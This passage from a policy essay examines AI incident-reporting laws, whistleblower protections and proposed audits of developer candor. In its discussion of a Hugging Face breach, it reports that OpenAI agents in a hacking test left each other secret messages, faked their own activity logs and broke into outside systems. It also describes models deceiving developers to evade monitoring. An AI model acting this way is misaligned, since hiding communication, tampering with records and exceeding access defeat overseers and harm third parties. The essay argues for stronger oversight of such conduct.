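- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means that a single event contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
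- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The European Union's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The code covers a wider range of harm than the state laws and sets a deadline for each type: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

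| Rules | Usual deadline | What starts the clock | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Concluding that an incident occurred, or knowing enough to reasonably believe it | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Knowing enough to reasonably believe it | The state's emergency agency and attorney general |
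| EU code | 2 to 15 days | Learning that the company's model was involved | The European Commission's AI Office |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on Monday, but the company's lawyers take three weeks to agree that it qualifies. Under New York's rule (New York State Senate, *Section 1422. Reporting*, 2026), the 72 hours would probably run from Monday. In California, the company could argue that it did not "discover" a critical safety incident until the lawyers had finished.

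A developer can meet every state deadline for reporting incidents without telling the public anything. California exempts these reports from public records requests, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, and so do New York and Illinois. California will produce a yearly summary without company names from 2027, and the other two states will follow in 2028 and 2029. The reporting rules do not require a developer to notify the victim. They call for only the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, whereas Cruise's regulator required companies to update their crash reports. The state laws therefore do much less to make reports complete and corrected than to make them prompt.

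The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition would help against an outright lie, but it would be harder to use against a company that quietly decided an incident fell below the threshold.

Nobody outside the state government can easily tell whether developers are complying with SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. If California's first summary shows no incidents, outsiders won't know whether none occurred or developers failed to report them.

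Still, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case for laws of this kind, arguing that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company's compliance with a narrow legal duty is modest evidence that it will be candid after an incident, while a proven violation would be strong evidence that it won't.

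### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. KQED reported that this was because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

Most of the law's definition does not apply, because nobody died or was hurt and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. But its category for deceptive models does not require any harm. According to Mission Local's account of METR's review, OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much like deceiving the developer to avoid its monitoring.

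The exclusion for tests is also narrower than KQED described. It applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state's position is easier to defend on the remaining requirement, that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the deception met that requirement, but the developer decides first, and OpenAI had no reason to argue that it did.

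An earlier version of the bill had a lower threshold for reporting. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. Later amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually caused harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The breach might well have been reportable under the July version, though a press release doesn't reliably show how a court would have read the text.

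California could require a short notice whenever a model breaks into someone else's systems, while excluding failed escapes and minor errors. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." Some limit is fair, since developers have recorded tens of thousands of episodes of misbehavior, more than a small office could read.

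OpenAI asked for something similar on August 21. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to treat conduct as serious if it could breach another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned California against burdensome rules by asking how hard the Space Race would have been under them. The new proposal would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident and perhaps the one involving the Australian health portal, but probably not the posts on the German wiki or the escape that OpenAI's staff saw in May. The request is a mildly good sign, but OpenAI made it while attorneys general were investigating the breach, and the rule would bind its competitors too.

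In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order does not change the definition in SB 53, because only the legislature can do that. SB 53 does direct the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, said California still needed to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

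### What employees may say

Employees who can safely contradict their company are better evidence than its documents, because an evasive company has more to fear from them. The new laws protect only some of these people. SB 53 covers staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported that this excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. Lawmakers removed contractors late in the negotiations. One contractor, Irregular, worked on the tests behind several of the summer's break-ins, and its staff might notice a problem that a developer preferred to keep quiet.

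Illinois will protect a similar group of employees. The May text of its act covers disclosures to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can deal with the problem. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Employees everywhere may still have some protection under other laws.

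An employee who knew in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the Australian portal, and that nobody had told Australia, would have had no protection under the Illinois law for telling the Australian government or a reporter, even if the law had been in force and had covered her. She could have gone to the state, but she would have struggled to show a violation because the break-in probably wasn't a reportable incident. She would have had to argue instead that it revealed a catastrophic risk. These protections are therefore weakest for the incidents a developer could most easily hide.

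From 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Executives who ignored a warning would then find it harder to claim that it had never reached them.

Developers' own policies are easier to inspect, but a less candid company can also copy them more easily. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after the scandal over its exit agreements. The agreements are more informative than the policy. Anthropic, which has a better reputation for safety, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those terms.

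An outsider can ask a developer for its current severance, confidentiality and stock agreements, along with a signed statement that no other terms restrict what staff may tell regulators or victims. A false statement would be risky, because every departing employee has a copy of the real agreement. Refusing to show even a blank form should count against a developer, since the form contains no technical secrets.

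Employees' statements to reporters require more careful interpretation. Mission Local reported in September that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and that an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over safety. This is good evidence that many employees are worried and that some feel free to say so, but it shows little about whether their employers hide incidents. The emails that two OpenAI employees sent to executives are much better evidence, because they have dates and recipients. A lack of leaks is not reassuring by itself, since employees may stay quiet out of fear as well as contentment.

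### Checks that could be run now

Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but they may not check whether a company reported all its incidents, which is the most relevant question here. In the May text, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and published reports, and so would look at the company's stated process for responding to incidents. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, which the auditor would not have to check.

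A large customer, an insurer or a government buyer could ask for more in a contract without waiting for new laws. Five checks would test candor more directly, and they appear here roughly in order of how hard they would be for an evasive company to pass:

| Check | Result that should raise trust | Result that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident drill | Within a day, staff draft notices to the victim and regulators that include the embarrassing facts | People who know the worst fact never reach the people writing the notices |
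| Unannounced test of reporting channels | A prompt answer that correctly explains which outside agencies the person may contact | No answer, or pressure to give a name |
| Audit of promised deadlines | A random sample contains no late or wrongly withheld cases | Staff moved cases to a slower track just before they were due |
| Outside access to incident logs | The auditor's own searches find nothing serious that the company left out | The company chooses the records, or cuts off access after an incident |
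| Outside custody of records | Daily deposits have no gaps and match the records the company later produces | Deposits stop, or records don't match, around the time of an incident |

In a drill, an auditor would invent an incident, plant evidence of it in a copy of the company's logs, and see what staff did. One planted fact should be embarrassing, such as an alert that someone had dismissed a month earlier. A drill might have shown Cruise that the people who brief regulators could go into a meeting without knowing what 100 of their colleagues knew. Security staff may object that a false alarm would distract them from real ones, but the auditor can reduce that risk by telling one or two senior people in advance and ending the exercise after a day. A bad result is more useful than a good one, because a company that can't assemble the facts in a drill is unlikely to do it in a crisis. A good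 result is only weak evidence of candor, since telling the truth about an invented incident wouldn't hurt the company.

Testing a reporting channel takes less effort. Soltes's hotline experiment shows how to do it, and some of this testing needs no permission because anyone can write to a developer's public security address. A tester could ask what a contractor should do after noticing that an AI model had reached a real company's server, or how an outside victim can reach someone who can search the developer's logs. Fake reports waste investigators' time and make them doubt real ones, but testers can avoid most of this harm by asking questions instead of making accusations, and they can reveal the test once an answer arrives. For the anonymous internal channels that Illinois will require, the company's directors could authorize the test and check whether the monthly updates arrived. Because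 a company can answer inquiries well and then ignore actual reports, this check should be combined with the next one.

OpenAI's deadlines of six and 12 business days give an auditor an exact standard to check, as long as the auditor can draw a random sample from all the cases that employees flagged. If the company had mishandled one case in ten on a long list, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If the company objects that the list describes unfixed security flaws, the auditor could examine the cases confidentially and publish only the number that were on time, late or withheld, with the reasons. Even a perfect score could miss awkward cases, because employees might have stopped flagging them.

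Access to the underlying logs deals with that problem, because the auditor can look for incidents that nobody flagged. The auditor must be free to choose the dates and the questions. Mission Local gives a longer window for OpenAI's outside review, June 26 to July 13, but also reports that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Under those terms, reviewers would learn little about candor even from a window of several years. With standing access, the auditor could compare the date staff first noted an incident with the date the company told the victim.

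Developers have serious reasons to be cautious about opening their logs, which may contain users' conversations, trade secrets and instructions for attacks. One possible compromise is in the Illinois text, which lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises, sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on copying or taking notes. Auditors would struggle to compare thousands of records without notes, so they should at least be able to keep a list of record numbers and dates. A company can show the logs and still withhold legal advice, though its lawyers may object that opening the logs would give up legal privilege. In US law, privilege generally protects what a company tells its lawyers and not the underlying facts.

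None of this helps if the company can alter the logs first. Outside custody would prevent that at modest cost. Each day the developer would calculate a hash of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit it with an independent custodian, who couldn't read the logs from the code. If the developer later produced an altered version, the codes would not match. This would also guard against tampering by the models themselves, which matters because OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own activity. A hash can prove that a file has disappeared but can't restore it, so the most important logs also need an encrypted copy, with the key divided so that neither the developer nor the custodian can read it alone.

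A store of copied logs would attract thieves, and privacy laws may require a developer to delete some of what it contains. Encryption and a fixed deletion date would solve most of these problems, and if a developer refused to do more, the hashes alone would still be useful. Some companies will also worry about court orders, but a custodian adds little legal risk for a developer that intends to keep its records, because a court could order either of them to hand the records over. A company can still deposit only what it recorded, so the deposits should include a daily count of test runs. An auditor can compare this count with the bills for computing power to see whether some tests left no logs.
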